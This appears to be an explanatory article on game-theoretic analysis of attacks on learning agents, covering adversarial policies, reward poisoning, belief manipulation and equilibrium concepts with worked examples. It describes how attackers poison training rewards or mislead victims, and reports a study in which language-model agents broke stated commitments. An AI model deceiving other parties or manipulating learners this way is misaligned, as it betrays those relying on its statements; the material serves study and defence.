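# Equilibrium concepts in the analysis of attacks on learning agents

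## What does a game-theoretic analysis of an attack on a learning agent consist of?

A learning agent is a program that improves its behaviour through experience. Most learning agents use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards those that earned high rewards. Researchers have applied this method to driving, negotiation and automated trading, where other parties sometimes have goals that differ from the agent's. One of these parties, the attacker, may try to change the behaviour of the agent, called the victim, for its own ends. The attacker's best action depends on how the victim will respond, and that response may depend on what the victim expects from the attacker. Such problems are usually analysed with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on the choices of several parties.

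The analyst first writes down a game, then specifies which parts of it the attacker controls, and finally picks a solution concept, which is a rule for deciding which outcomes of the game count as predictions of play. Together these determine how much the attacker stands to gain and the victim to lose. The predicted damage may depend heavily on the solution concept.

### Games, policies and values

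In the simplest kind of game the players act once and at the same time. Each has a finite list of actions, and a table gives every player a payoff for each combination. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and its payoff is the average over the resulting outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which the row player cooperates half the time and the column player a quarter of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.125 for mutual cooperation, 0.375 for the row player cooperating alone, 0.125 for the column player cooperating alone and 0.375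 for mutual defection. The row player's expected payoff is 1.375 and the column player's is 2.625. The multiplication is valid only because each player draws its action privately, without seeing the other's draw.

Learning agents usually act many times, in circumstances that change as they act, and a Markov game models this situation. At each step the players observe the current state and choose actions simultaneously, and their joint action determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action probabilities in each state, so in a one-step game a policy is the same as a mixed strategy. The value of a state to a player is the player's expected total reward from that state onward, given everyone's policies. Many analyses discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1.

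Garrido-Merchán gives a Markov game small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, and play alternates between them whatever the players do. These are the row player's payoffs:

| Row player's action | State 0, column plays first | State 0, column plays second | State 1, column plays first | State 1, column plays second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Second** | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

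The column player receives the negative of each number, so the game is zero-sum. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that in both states the row player chooses its first action with probability 0.8 and the column player with probability 0.25. The row player's average payoff is then −0.3 in state 0 and 1.75 in state 1. Its values satisfy V(0) = −0.3 + 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1.75 + 0.9 V(0), so V(0) is about 6.71 and V(1) about 7.79. These values describe this pair of policies and help little in predicting how the row player would do against other opponents, which is what an attacker cares about.

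### What the attacker controls

In the most direct attack, the attacker plays as the victim's opponent. The players are the attacker and the victim, and the attacker controls only its own actions. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) studied this attack in simulated contests between humanoid robots. It assumed that the victim has finished training and follows a fixed policy, which is how developers often deploy such systems. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary one-player learning problem and only has to find a best response, meaning a policy that earns it the most against the policies the other players are using.

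In one contest, the victim had to run past a blocker. A normal opponent stopped the victim in 47% of episodes, and the trained attacker did so in 86%. The attacker never stood up, and won by lying in positions that disrupted the victim's behaviour. When the victim saw a fixed, typical starting position instead of its opponent's actual position, it won 99% of the time.

The two-state game is a small example of the same thing. Suppose the row player is the victim, with the policy described above, and the column player is the attacker. Neither player's action affects the next state, so the attacker picks the action that is worst for the victim in each state. In state 0 this is its second action, against which the victim averages −0.6, and in state 1 it is its first, against which the victim averages 0.4. The victim's value at state 0 falls from 6.71 to −1.26.

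An attacker may control the victim's opponent only part of the time. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) let the attacker's policy act with probability ε at each step and the opponent's original policy act otherwise. They treat the game as zero-sum, even if the two agents were originally partners, because the attacker now aims to minimise the victim's reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the victim's value can fall by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This bound is loose. At γ = 0.9 it equals 200ε, but the victim's value can never exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05.

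A second kind of attack corrupts training. The players are the learning agents, and the attacker is usually not a player. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who edits the rewards in a stored dataset before several agents learn from it. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who intervenes between the agents and their environment while they learn. It can replace an action before the environment receives it, or a reward before the agent does, and the agents do not know it is there. In both papers, the attacker typically wants each agent to learn a target policy and tries to tamper as little as possible.

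In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) exclude the party who rewrites the payoffs from the set of players, because it chooses an entire reward function and commits to that choice before play begins. Other researchers do model the poisoner as a player. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains the learner and the poisoner against each other, looking for a point where neither can improve by changing only its own strategy. This makes sense for a defence, because the learner is preparing for an attack it expects.

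The third kind of attack targets the victim's beliefs and leaves the payoffs and training data unchanged. In *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is again one of two players and knows both players' true rewards. The victim knows its own rewards but has only a false account of the attacker's, which the attacker can spread through outside sources. The attacker therefore controls both its own policy and the preferences it appears to have.

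An attacker can tell such a lie through its actions alone. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy first and a follower responds. The leader learns the follower's preferences by watching its responses, so the follower can mislead the leader by responding as though it had different preferences. In the paper's example, a follower that would earn α, a number between 0 and 1, by responding honestly can raise its payoff to 1 this way if the leader breaks ties in the follower's favour.

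Lying about preferences is different from lying about plans. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three language models in six repeated games and found that they often broke commitments they had stated. How often they did so depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke its commitments in 96.7% of trials of one game and 15.3% of another. The experiment shows that language-model agents will mislead other players about their plans, but it does not test whether they would misstate their preferences.

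### Best responses, dominance and equilibrium

A best response is easy to find when the other players' policies are known. The remaining definitions are different ways of handling the more common case, in which those policies are unknown.

A strictly dominant action is better for a player than any of their other actions, whatever the others do. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is strictly dominant because it yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A strictly dominated action is worse than one particular alternative whatever the others do, as cooperating is worse than defecting. The alternative may be a mixture, which chooses between actions at random. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a player has three actions with payoffs of 4, 0 and 1 if the opponent goes left, and 0, 4 and 1 if the opponent goes right. Neither of the first two actions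 always beats the third, but tossing a coin to choose between them yields 2 on average in both cases, so the third action is strictly dominated.

Dominance is attractive to an attacker because it requires few assumptions about the victim. Wu and colleagues assume only that learners avoid dominated actions, and edit the rewards until the target action is strictly dominant for each learner. In the prisoner's dilemma table, the attacker would raise each player's payoff for cooperating from 3 to just over 5 when the other player cooperates, and from 0 to just over 1 when the other player defects. Both players would then cooperate, whatever each believed about the other.

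Many games have no dominant actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen policies from which no single player gains by deviating, so each policy is a best response to the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation gives both players a higher payoff, but either could gain 2 by defecting, so it counts as an approximate equilibrium only if the analyst ignores gains as large as 2.

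In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Neither player has a dominant action, because the better choice depends on what the other shows. No single cell is an equilibrium, because the loser in each would gain by switching. Any equilibrium therefore requires randomising. Suppose the row player shows heads with probability p. The column player then expects 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails. If p is above one half, the column player strictly prefers tails, but against certain tails the row player should never show heads, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out p below one half, and by symmetry it applies to the column player's policy too. The only Nash equilibrium has both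 players showing heads half the time, with an expected payoff of 0 each.

The row player could have reached this policy without predicting anything about its opponent. A maximin policy maximises a player's worst-case payoff over everything the opponent could do. If the row player shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. The lower of these is 0 at p = ½ and negative otherwise, so p = ½ is the maximin policy. The same calculation applies to the column player, so the two maximin policies together are the Nash equilibrium.

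This holds in every two-player zero-sum game, by the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928, and also in discounted zero-sum Markov games. In the two-state game, a maximin row player randomises evenly in both states and guarantees itself about 4.74 from state 0. The policy examined earlier earned 6.71 against one particular opponent but far less against an attacker. Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy need not be a maximin strategy, so the analyst has to choose between the two concepts.

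### What the solution concept is for

An attack analysis uses a solution concept partly to predict what the victim will learn or play. Han and colleagues include the solution concept in the definition of the players, alongside their number and their actions. They also point out that a game may have several Nash equilibria, and the analyst cannot tell which one will occur. When an attacker tampers with training, how much they must do depends on the predicted outcome. Liu and Lai note that making the target policy the only Nash equilibrium may not be enough, because existing algorithms can settle on a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser kind of outcome, that never uses the target actions.

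According to Garrido-Merchán, game theorists treat a solution concept as a consistent account of rational players and do not claim that anyone will reach it, while reinforcement learning researchers treat it as the point an algorithm should reach. An attack analysis needs the second reading, because a forecast that assumes an equilibrium is unsupported if the victim's algorithm does not approach that equilibrium, even if the mathematics is sound.

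The analysis must also describe what the victim believes about its opponent. In the model of McMahan and colleagues, the victim has a belief set, which contains the attacker policies it considers possible, and it plays the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. If the victim trusts its opponent to be rational, it may include only policies that belong to some Nash equilibrium of the game as it understands it. Including every policy, because the victim assumes nothing about its opponent, makes this rule the same as maximin.

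An example from the same paper shows how much can hang on this. The victim chooses the row and the attacker the column, and each cell lists the victim's true payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

With honest information, a Nash analysis predicts that the victim plays Down and the attacker earns 0. (The game has more than one Nash equilibrium, although McMahan and colleagues call Down and Left the only one. An attacker facing Down earns 0 either way, so it may mix Left and Right, provided it plays Left at least half the time. The victim plays Down in all of these equilibria.) If the attacker convinces the victim that the attacker earns 1 from Right and 0 from Left, Right appears strictly dominant for the attacker, so a victim who expects Nash play chooses Up. The attacker then plays Left and earns 5.

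A maximin victim ignores the story. Its own payoffs have the same structure as matching pennies, so it randomises evenly and secures ½ whatever happens. The attacker's best reply is Left, worth 2.5 on average. These are the attacker's predicted payoffs:

| How the victim reasons | Attacker is honest | Attacker lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects Nash play** | 0 | 5 |
| **Plays maximin** | 2.5 | 2.5 |

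The lie gains the attacker 5 against a Nash-reasoning victim and nothing against a maximin victim. But if the attacker is honest and plays Left, the maximin victim earns ½ instead of the 1 that the Nash-reasoning victim would have earned, and it gives the attacker 2.5 that it could have withheld.

Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a similar result for a deceiver who announces a false payoff table in a zero-sum game. Lying gains the deceiver nothing if it must guard against every possible response, so it may as well play its equilibrium policy for the true game. Lying can benefit the deceiver if it can count on the victim to play an equilibrium policy for the announced game. In their model, a victim who knows only that the announcement may be off by a limited amount, and prepares for the worst, still plays exactly as a trusting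 victim would. Unlike the victim in the previous example, this one does not know its own true payoffs, so it has no reliable basis for choosing a different policy.

In some games, the choice of equilibrium concept makes no difference. Han and colleagues show that if a two-player zero-sum game has a cell from which either player would do strictly worse by deviating alone, that cell is the only Nash equilibrium and the only coarse correlated equilibrium. An attacker who rewrites the payoffs to create such a cell therefore does not need to know which kind of equilibrium the victims' algorithms will find.

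## What does a coarse correlated equilibrium require, and how is one computed?

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose their actions independently. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria do not require this. Both describe play by a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of actions. The players' choices can therefore be correlated, like those of drivers on crossing roads who follow the same traffic light.

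### Recommendations and deviations

A correlated equilibrium (CE) can be described using a mediator who draws one combination of actions from a joint distribution that all the players know, and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a CE if no player gains by disobeying after hearing its recommendation, as long as the others obey. Robert Aumann introduced the CE in 1974.

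Garrido-Merchán illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The mediator tells both drivers to swerve with probability ½, only the row driver to go straight with probability ¼, and only the column driver to go straight with probability ¼. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. A driver who hears "swerve" infers that the other will swerve with probability ⅔, so both actions earn 14/3 on average. Neither driver therefore gains by disobeying. Each averages 5.25, compared with 14/3 (about 4.67) in the Nash equilibrium in which both randomise.

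Coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) gives players fewer ways to deviate. Before the mediator recommends an action, each player must decide whether to follow the recommendation or play one fixed action instead. The distribution is a CCE if no player prefers a fixed action. The concept is usually credited to a 1978 paper by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial, although *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2025) traces its conditions to work by James Hannan in 1957.

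In symbols, let σ(a) be the probability of the combination a, let uᵢ(a) be player i's payoff from it, and let a₋ᵢ be the other players' part of a. A rule φ assigns a replacement to each of player i's actions. The distribution σ is a CE if, for every player i and every rule φ,

Σ σ(a) uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) ≤ Σ σ(a) uᵢ(a),

where both sums run over all combinations a. It is a CCE if, for every player i and every fixed action b,

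Σ σ(a) uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) ≤ Σ σ(a) uᵢ(a).

For an ε-approximate equilibrium of either kind, add ε to the right-hand side.

Every CE is a CCE, because "always play b" is one of the possible rules φ. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CE. Its players draw their actions independently, so a player who hears its own action learns nothing about the others' actions, and every action it plays with positive probability is already a best response to their policies. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, it also has a CE and a CCE. If the players act independently, the three concepts coincide, because a player who cannot gain from any fixed action cannot gain from a mixture of them either.

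### The three ties in rock-paper-scissors

In games with two players and two actions each, every CCE is also a CE. A player who switches to "always swerve" changes its behaviour only when the mediator would have said "straight", so committing in advance restricts the player no more than waiting for the recommendation would. CCE and CE first differ with three actions. Garrido-Merchán shows this in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

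Suppose the mediator chooses each of the three ties with probability ⅓. Both players earn 0 if they obey. If one player commits to rock instead, the other still plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, so the player who committed ties, loses and wins equally often and again averages 0. The same holds for committing to paper or scissors. No fixed action does better than obeying, so the distribution is a CCE.

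It is not a CE, because a player who hears "rock" knows that its opponent has also heard "rock" and can win by playing paper. That replacement alone gains the player ⅓ per round on average. A player who also replaces paper with scissors and scissors with rock wins every round.

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose independently and uniformly at random. The game is zero-sum and symmetric, so its value is 0, and an equilibrium policy must earn at least 0 against every action. Suppose the policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. It earns p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These three payoffs add up to 0 and none can be negative, so all three must be 0, which makes r, p and s equal. According to Garrido-Merchán, the uniform distribution over all nine combinations of actions is also the only CE.

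This example contradicts the claim in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review by Hartline (2026), that Nash equilibrium, CE and CCE are the same in every two-player zero-sum game. All three concepts give the same payoffs. In a CCE each player earns at least its maximin value, since otherwise some fixed action would do better. The two maximin values add up to zero, so neither player can earn more. Each player's own action probabilities also form a maximin policy. The joint distributions can still differ, as the three ties show.

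### From regret to equilibrium

Players can reach these distributions without a mediator. If they play the same game T times, let σ̂(a) be the fraction of rounds in which they played the combination of actions a. A player's average external regret is how much more it would have earned per round by always playing the best fixed action while the other players' moves stayed the same. If every player's average external regret is at most ε, then σ̂ is an ε-approximate CCE.

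The proof groups the rounds by the combination of actions played. Each combination contributes its payoff once for every round in which it occurred, so player i's average payoff is Σ σ̂(a) uᵢ(a). Always playing b would have given the player an average of Σ σ̂(a) uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ). By assumption, the second average exceeds the first by at most ε for every player i and every action b, which is the definition of an ε-approximate CCE. Conversely, if a record of play is an ε-approximate CCE, every player's average regret is at most ε.

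When players randomise, an analyst can average the joint distributions that their policies produce in each round, ignoring the actions they happened to draw. Ha (2026) notes in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that, under this average, the most any player can gain by switching to a fixed action is exactly the largest total regret of any player divided by T, the number of rounds.

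Each player's regret affects only that player's inequalities. A victim with low regret therefore satisfies its CCE conditions against any attacker, but the record is an approximate CCE only if the attacker also has low regret.

A player's swap regret is how much more it would have earned under the best rule φ, which replaces every play of an action a with φ(a). The same regrouping shows that if every player's average swap regret is at most ε, the record is an ε-approximate CE. Two players who cycle through the three ties in rock-paper-scissors have no external regret, but each has an average swap regret of 1.

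Players can have low regret even if their policies never converge. In Hartline's example, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties hurt both players, the players start with rock against scissors and then take turns switching to a best response. Their actions keep cycling through the six combinations that are not ties, but the record of play approaches an even mixture of those six, which is a CE.

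### Linear programming

An analyst who knows all the payoffs can compute a CE or CCE directly by solving a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities σ(a), and the CE and CCE conditions are linear in them. Standard software solves linear programs quickly. The Nash conditions involve products of different players' probabilities, which is one reason Nash equilibria are harder to compute.

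As Ahunbay and Bichler describe it, the program has one variable for each combination of actions and one constraint that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing a CCE adds one constraint for each action of each player. Computing a CE instead adds one for each ordered pair of different actions of each player, because the player might replace the first with the second. Rock-paper-scissors has 9 variables, with 7 constraints for a CCE and 13 for a CE.

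The analyst can also choose which equilibrium to look for, such as the one that is best for the attacker or worst for the victim. In chicken, the CE described above has the highest total payoff, 10.5. The number of variables limits the method. With ten players who have ten actions each, a CCE needs only 101 constraints but ten billion variables, one for each combination of actions.

### Hedge

Learning algorithms avoid listing every combination. One of the simplest is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, which one player can run without knowing anyone else's payoffs. It starts from uniform probabilities. After each round the player multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that depends on what the action would have earned, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

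pₜ₊₁(a) = pₜ(a) exp(η uₜ(a)) / Σ pₜ(b) exp(η uₜ(b)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions b. Here uₜ(a) is the payoff that action a would have earned in round t, and the learning rate η sets the size of the adjustments. If η is ln 2, about 0.69, an action that would have earned 1 doubles its weight, and one that would have earned −1 halves it. That is much faster than a sensible learner would adjust, but it keeps the fractions simple. Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who shows paper and then rock:

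| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy in round 1** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Payoffs against paper** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Policy in round 2** | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| **Payoffs against rock** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Policy in round 3** | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The learner's expected payoff is 0 in the first round and −2/7 in the second. Playing paper both times would have earned a total of 1, so the learner's total external regret is 9/7.

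The average regret falls towards zero over many rounds. For a player with k actions and payoffs that span a range of h, Hartline gives a bound of 2h√(ln k / T) after T rounds, if the learning rate is chosen to suit T. In rock-paper-scissors h is 2 and k is 3, so the expected average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.042, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee requires the learner to randomise, because an opponent who can predict its actions can make it earn the minimum in every round while some fixed action does well.

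Hedge does not guarantee low swap regret, but a learner can achieve it by combining several copies of Hedge. In a construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, which Hartline describes, the learner runs one copy for each of its k actions. Each copy recommends a policy, and the learner finds action probabilities that stay the same if it first draws a copy with those probabilities and then follows that copy's recommendation. If the first copy recommends (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.3, 0.7), the learner plays (0.75, 0.25), because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. It then updates each copy with the round's payoffs, multiplied by the probability of drawing that copy. Each copy in effect learns the best replacement for its own action, and the average swap regret is at most k times the average external regret of a single copy.

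### Faster rates when everyone learns

Hedge's average regret shrinks like 1/√T, and no algorithm can improve on that rate against an arbitrary opponent. But when the opponents are also learners who adjust gradually, the latest payoffs predict the next ones well. Optimistic Hedge therefore replaces uₜ in the update with 2uₜ − uₜ₋₁, which in effect counts the latest payoffs twice. After the first round of the example above, its policy would be (1/21, 4/21, 16/21). Its expected payoff in the second round would be −4/7, twice the loss under plain Hedge, because the opponent switched abruptly.

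Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, proved that when every player uses Optimistic Hedge with a suitable learning rate, each player's total regret grows no faster than log⁴ T. Average play therefore approaches a CCE at a rate of roughly 1/T. They note that under plain Hedge total regret can grow like √T even with two players and two actions each. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) improved this bound to log T. Ha then proved that, with a small enough fixed learning rate, total regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts, but the proof does not show how large the constant is.

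Regret depends heavily on the number of players. In *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) showed that for two players with n actions each, the constant can be as low as order n log n. For three players, they constructed games in which some player's regret is exponential in n. Unless the learning rate is exponentially small, that player's regret grows in proportion to T. The logarithmic bound still holds because it assumes a lower learning rate for longer games.

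In these games, two players fall into a four-round cycle, and the third player's predictions are always out of phase with it. Dagan and colleagues calculate that a small oscillation in the payoffs changes regret roughly in proportion to ½ − cos ω, where ω is the angle by which the oscillation advances each round. So oscillations with a period longer than six rounds reduce regret, and shorter ones increase it.

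The faster rates also come with large constants. Dagan and colleagues give an explicit version of the logarithmic bound. For two players with three actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, this version falls below Hartline's bound for plain Hedge only after about 24 billion rounds, though Optimistic Hedge may do better than this in practice. A more basic problem in an attack is that the faster rates assume all players run the algorithm with the same learning rate, which an attacker has no reason to do. The victim then has only the 1/√T guarantee, provided it tunes its learning rate suitably.

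Some optimistic learners reach an exact CCE after finitely many rounds. In *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated*, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) studied a related family of algorithms in two-player games. They found that either the players come close to a Nash equilibrium at some point, or their average play is a strong CCE, in which any player who switched to a fixed action would do strictly worse. Their theorem requires a smoothness condition that Optimistic Hedge does not meet.

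### Semicoarse equilibria

A CCE forbids gains from fixed actions, while a CE forbids gains from every replacement rule. Ahunbay and Bichler define an intermediate concept for players who learn by projected gradient ascent. After each round, such a player moves its policy in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, and then takes the nearest valid set of probabilities. If the size of these steps decreases suitably, the average play approaches a semicoarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains from either of two kinds of rule:

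- The player picks a set of actions. Whenever it would have played one of them, it plays a random action from outside the set.
- The player arranges some of its actions in a cycle. Whenever it would have played one of them, it plays one of that action's two neighbours, chosen at random.

Switching to a fixed action b is a rule of the first kind, with a set that contains every action except b, so every semicoarse equilibrium is a CCE. A CE also rules out profitable deviations of both kinds, because a random replacement is an average of definite ones, so every CE is semicoarse. Ahunbay and Bichler reverse this relationship when they describe the semicoarse equilibria as a subset of the CEs.

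The three ties in rock-paper-scissors confirm the order. If a player replaces rock with a random choice between paper and scissors, it wins half of those rounds and loses half, so it gains 0 on average. All the other permitted rules also gain 0, so the distribution is semicoarse even though it is not a CE.

Another example from Ahunbay and Bichler separates semicoarse equilibria from CCEs. The row player always earns 0, and the table lists the column player's payoffs:

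| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the mediator chooses (Top, Left) with probability 0.4, (Bottom, Right) with probability 0.4, and each of the two Middle cells with probability 0.1. The column player earns 0.8 by obeying and would earn 0.5 by always playing Left or always playing Right, so the distribution is a CCE. But if the player tossed a coin between Left and Right whenever it was told to play Middle, it would win half of those rounds and raise its average payoff by 0.1. The distribution is therefore not semicoarse, and gradient learners would not keep playing Middle.

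The extra conditions can change a prediction considerably. Ahunbay and Bichler consider two firms that have no costs and compete on price, where the cheaper firm serves the whole market and demand falls as the price rises. In some CCEs, both firms charge well above cost. But when the available prices are evenly spaced, both firms charge either zero or the lowest positive price in every semicoarse equilibrium. This result depends on how the analyst models the choices, since changing the spacing of the available actions can change the set of semicoarse equilibria. Adding duplicate actions, by contrast, makes no real difference to the CEs or CCEs.

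### Markov games

A player who deviates from a CCE in a Markov game can adopt a different policy for the whole game, but must choose it without seeing any recommendations. If the game has a known last step and the analyst knows the rewards and transition probabilities, the analyst can find a CCE by backward induction. The analyst treats each state at the last step as a one-step game, finds a CCE for it, and records each player's expected payoff. At the step before, the analyst adds the expected value of the next state to each immediate reward and solves the resulting one-step games. The analyst repeats this for each earlier step, back to the first.

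Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. If both cooperate, they then play chicken. Otherwise they play the prisoner's dilemma again. The analyst starts with the second step. In the prisoner's dilemma the only CCE is mutual defection, worth 1 to each player. In chicken the analyst might choose the CE worth 5.25 to each. Adding these values to the rewards of the first step gives:

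| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8.25, 8.25 | 1, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium of the first step, because a player who defects gets 6 instead of 8.25. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If the analyst had chosen the equilibrium of chicken in which only the column player goes straight, the row player would have earned 2 there and 5 in total from cooperating, so it would have preferred to defect for 6. The choice of equilibrium at later steps can therefore determine which equilibria exist at earlier steps.

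The method works because the mediator makes a fresh draw in every state, so players learn nothing about future recommendations from past play. At the last step, no player can gain by deviating. At each earlier step, players cannot gain by deviating later, so they face the one-step game that the analyst has solved. If the one-step solutions are approximate, their errors add up over the steps. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) uses a similar backward pass for a stricter concept, in which players see their entire recommended policy before deciding whether to follow it. Its algorithm divides the permitted error by the number of steps.

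Backward induction computes an equilibrium in which no player can gain by deviating, starting from any state. A weaker definition rules out profitable deviations only from the states where the game may start, and *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) gives an example that meets only the weaker definition. The difference matters for attacks because an attacker may be able to steer the game into a state that play would not normally reach.

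*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) explains that the link between regret and equilibrium also holds in Markov games, with whole policies in place of actions. The link is harder to use there because, according to Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *V-Learning*, no computationally efficient no-regret algorithm exists for Markov games in general. Their algorithm, V-learning, avoids this problem by running a separate learner for each state at each step.

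Each agent runs V-learning without a central computer and without seeing the other agents' actions. For every state and step, the agent keeps an estimate of its total future reward and a learner that chooses its action. After acting, the agent calculates the sum of the reward it received and its estimate for the next state. It gives this sum to the learner as the action's payoff, and moves its estimate for the current state towards the same sum, plus a bonus if it has rarely visited that state.

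These learners cannot be plain Hedge, because the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. A standard remedy, which Hartline explains, is to divide that payoff by the action's probability and record 0 for every other action. If an agent plays an action with probability ¼ and earns 1, it records 4. The recorded payoffs are then correct on average.

Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning finds an ε-approximate CCE within about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, and A is the largest number of actions any agent has. Finding a CE takes A times as many episodes. Neither bound grows with the number of agents, whereas earlier methods needed a number of episodes proportional to the number of joint actions.

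More recent work improves on these results in particular settings. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to games in which each agent's reward depends only on its own action and a summary of the other agents' actions. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) proves that a different algorithm converges to a CCE at a rate of log T / T, though the constant in the bound grows with the number of players and grows steeply with the number of steps.

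Liu and Lai used V-learning as the victims' algorithm in their analysis of poisoning attacks. The agents train separately, but the equilibrium they learn is a joint distribution. To play it after training, they replay policies from randomly chosen training episodes, and they need shared randomness so that they all choose the same episodes.

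## Why use it instead of Nash equilibrium or dominant strategies?

Every finite game has a CCE, and both linear programming and ordinary learning algorithms can find one. By contrast, most games have no dominant actions, and no known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game. However, a CCE is a weaker prediction than a Nash equilibrium, and in some Markov games it is just as hard to compute.

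### Existence and multiplicity

If payoffs are independent random numbers, dominant actions become rarer as the game grows. A player with n actions has a strictly dominant one only if the same action is best against all m of the opponent's actions. This happens with probability n^(1−m), which is ½ for two actions each, 1/9 for three and one in a billion for ten. Real games are not random, and an attacker who edits the payoffs can create a dominant action on purpose, but an analyst cannot count on finding one.

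Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but it may have many. Suppose two players each choose one of n actions, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For any non-empty set of actions, both players randomising evenly over that set is an equilibrium, so the game has 2ⁿ − 1 Nash equilibria, or 1,023 with ten actions. Players who expect different equilibria can also do badly. In chicken, if each driver expects the equilibrium in which only the other swerves, both go straight and earn 0.

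CCEs are easier for an analyst to search than Nash equilibria, although they don't narrow the prediction. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, and so is every average of two CCEs, so a game with several Nash equilibria has infinitely many CCEs. A linear program can find the victim's worst CCE, and the victim's payoff there is a lower limit on its payoff in every Nash equilibrium. In chicken this limit is 2 for the row driver, who can guarantee 2 by swerving and earns exactly that when only the other driver goes straight. In other games the limit may be too pessimistic, because the worst CCE may be much worse for the victim than any Nash equilibrium.

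### Why Nash equilibria are hard to compute

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. They often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but this method suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. It doesn't suit Nash equilibrium, because a game always has one and the difficulty is in finding it.

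A class of problems called PPAD captures this kind of difficulty. Its standard example, EndOfALine, is about a network of up to 2ⁿ points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. Two small circuits compute the next and previous points on a line. Given a point where one line starts, the task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends. Such a point must exist because the given line is finite and so has an end. But following the line could take about 2ⁿ steps, roughly 10³⁰ if n is 100, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

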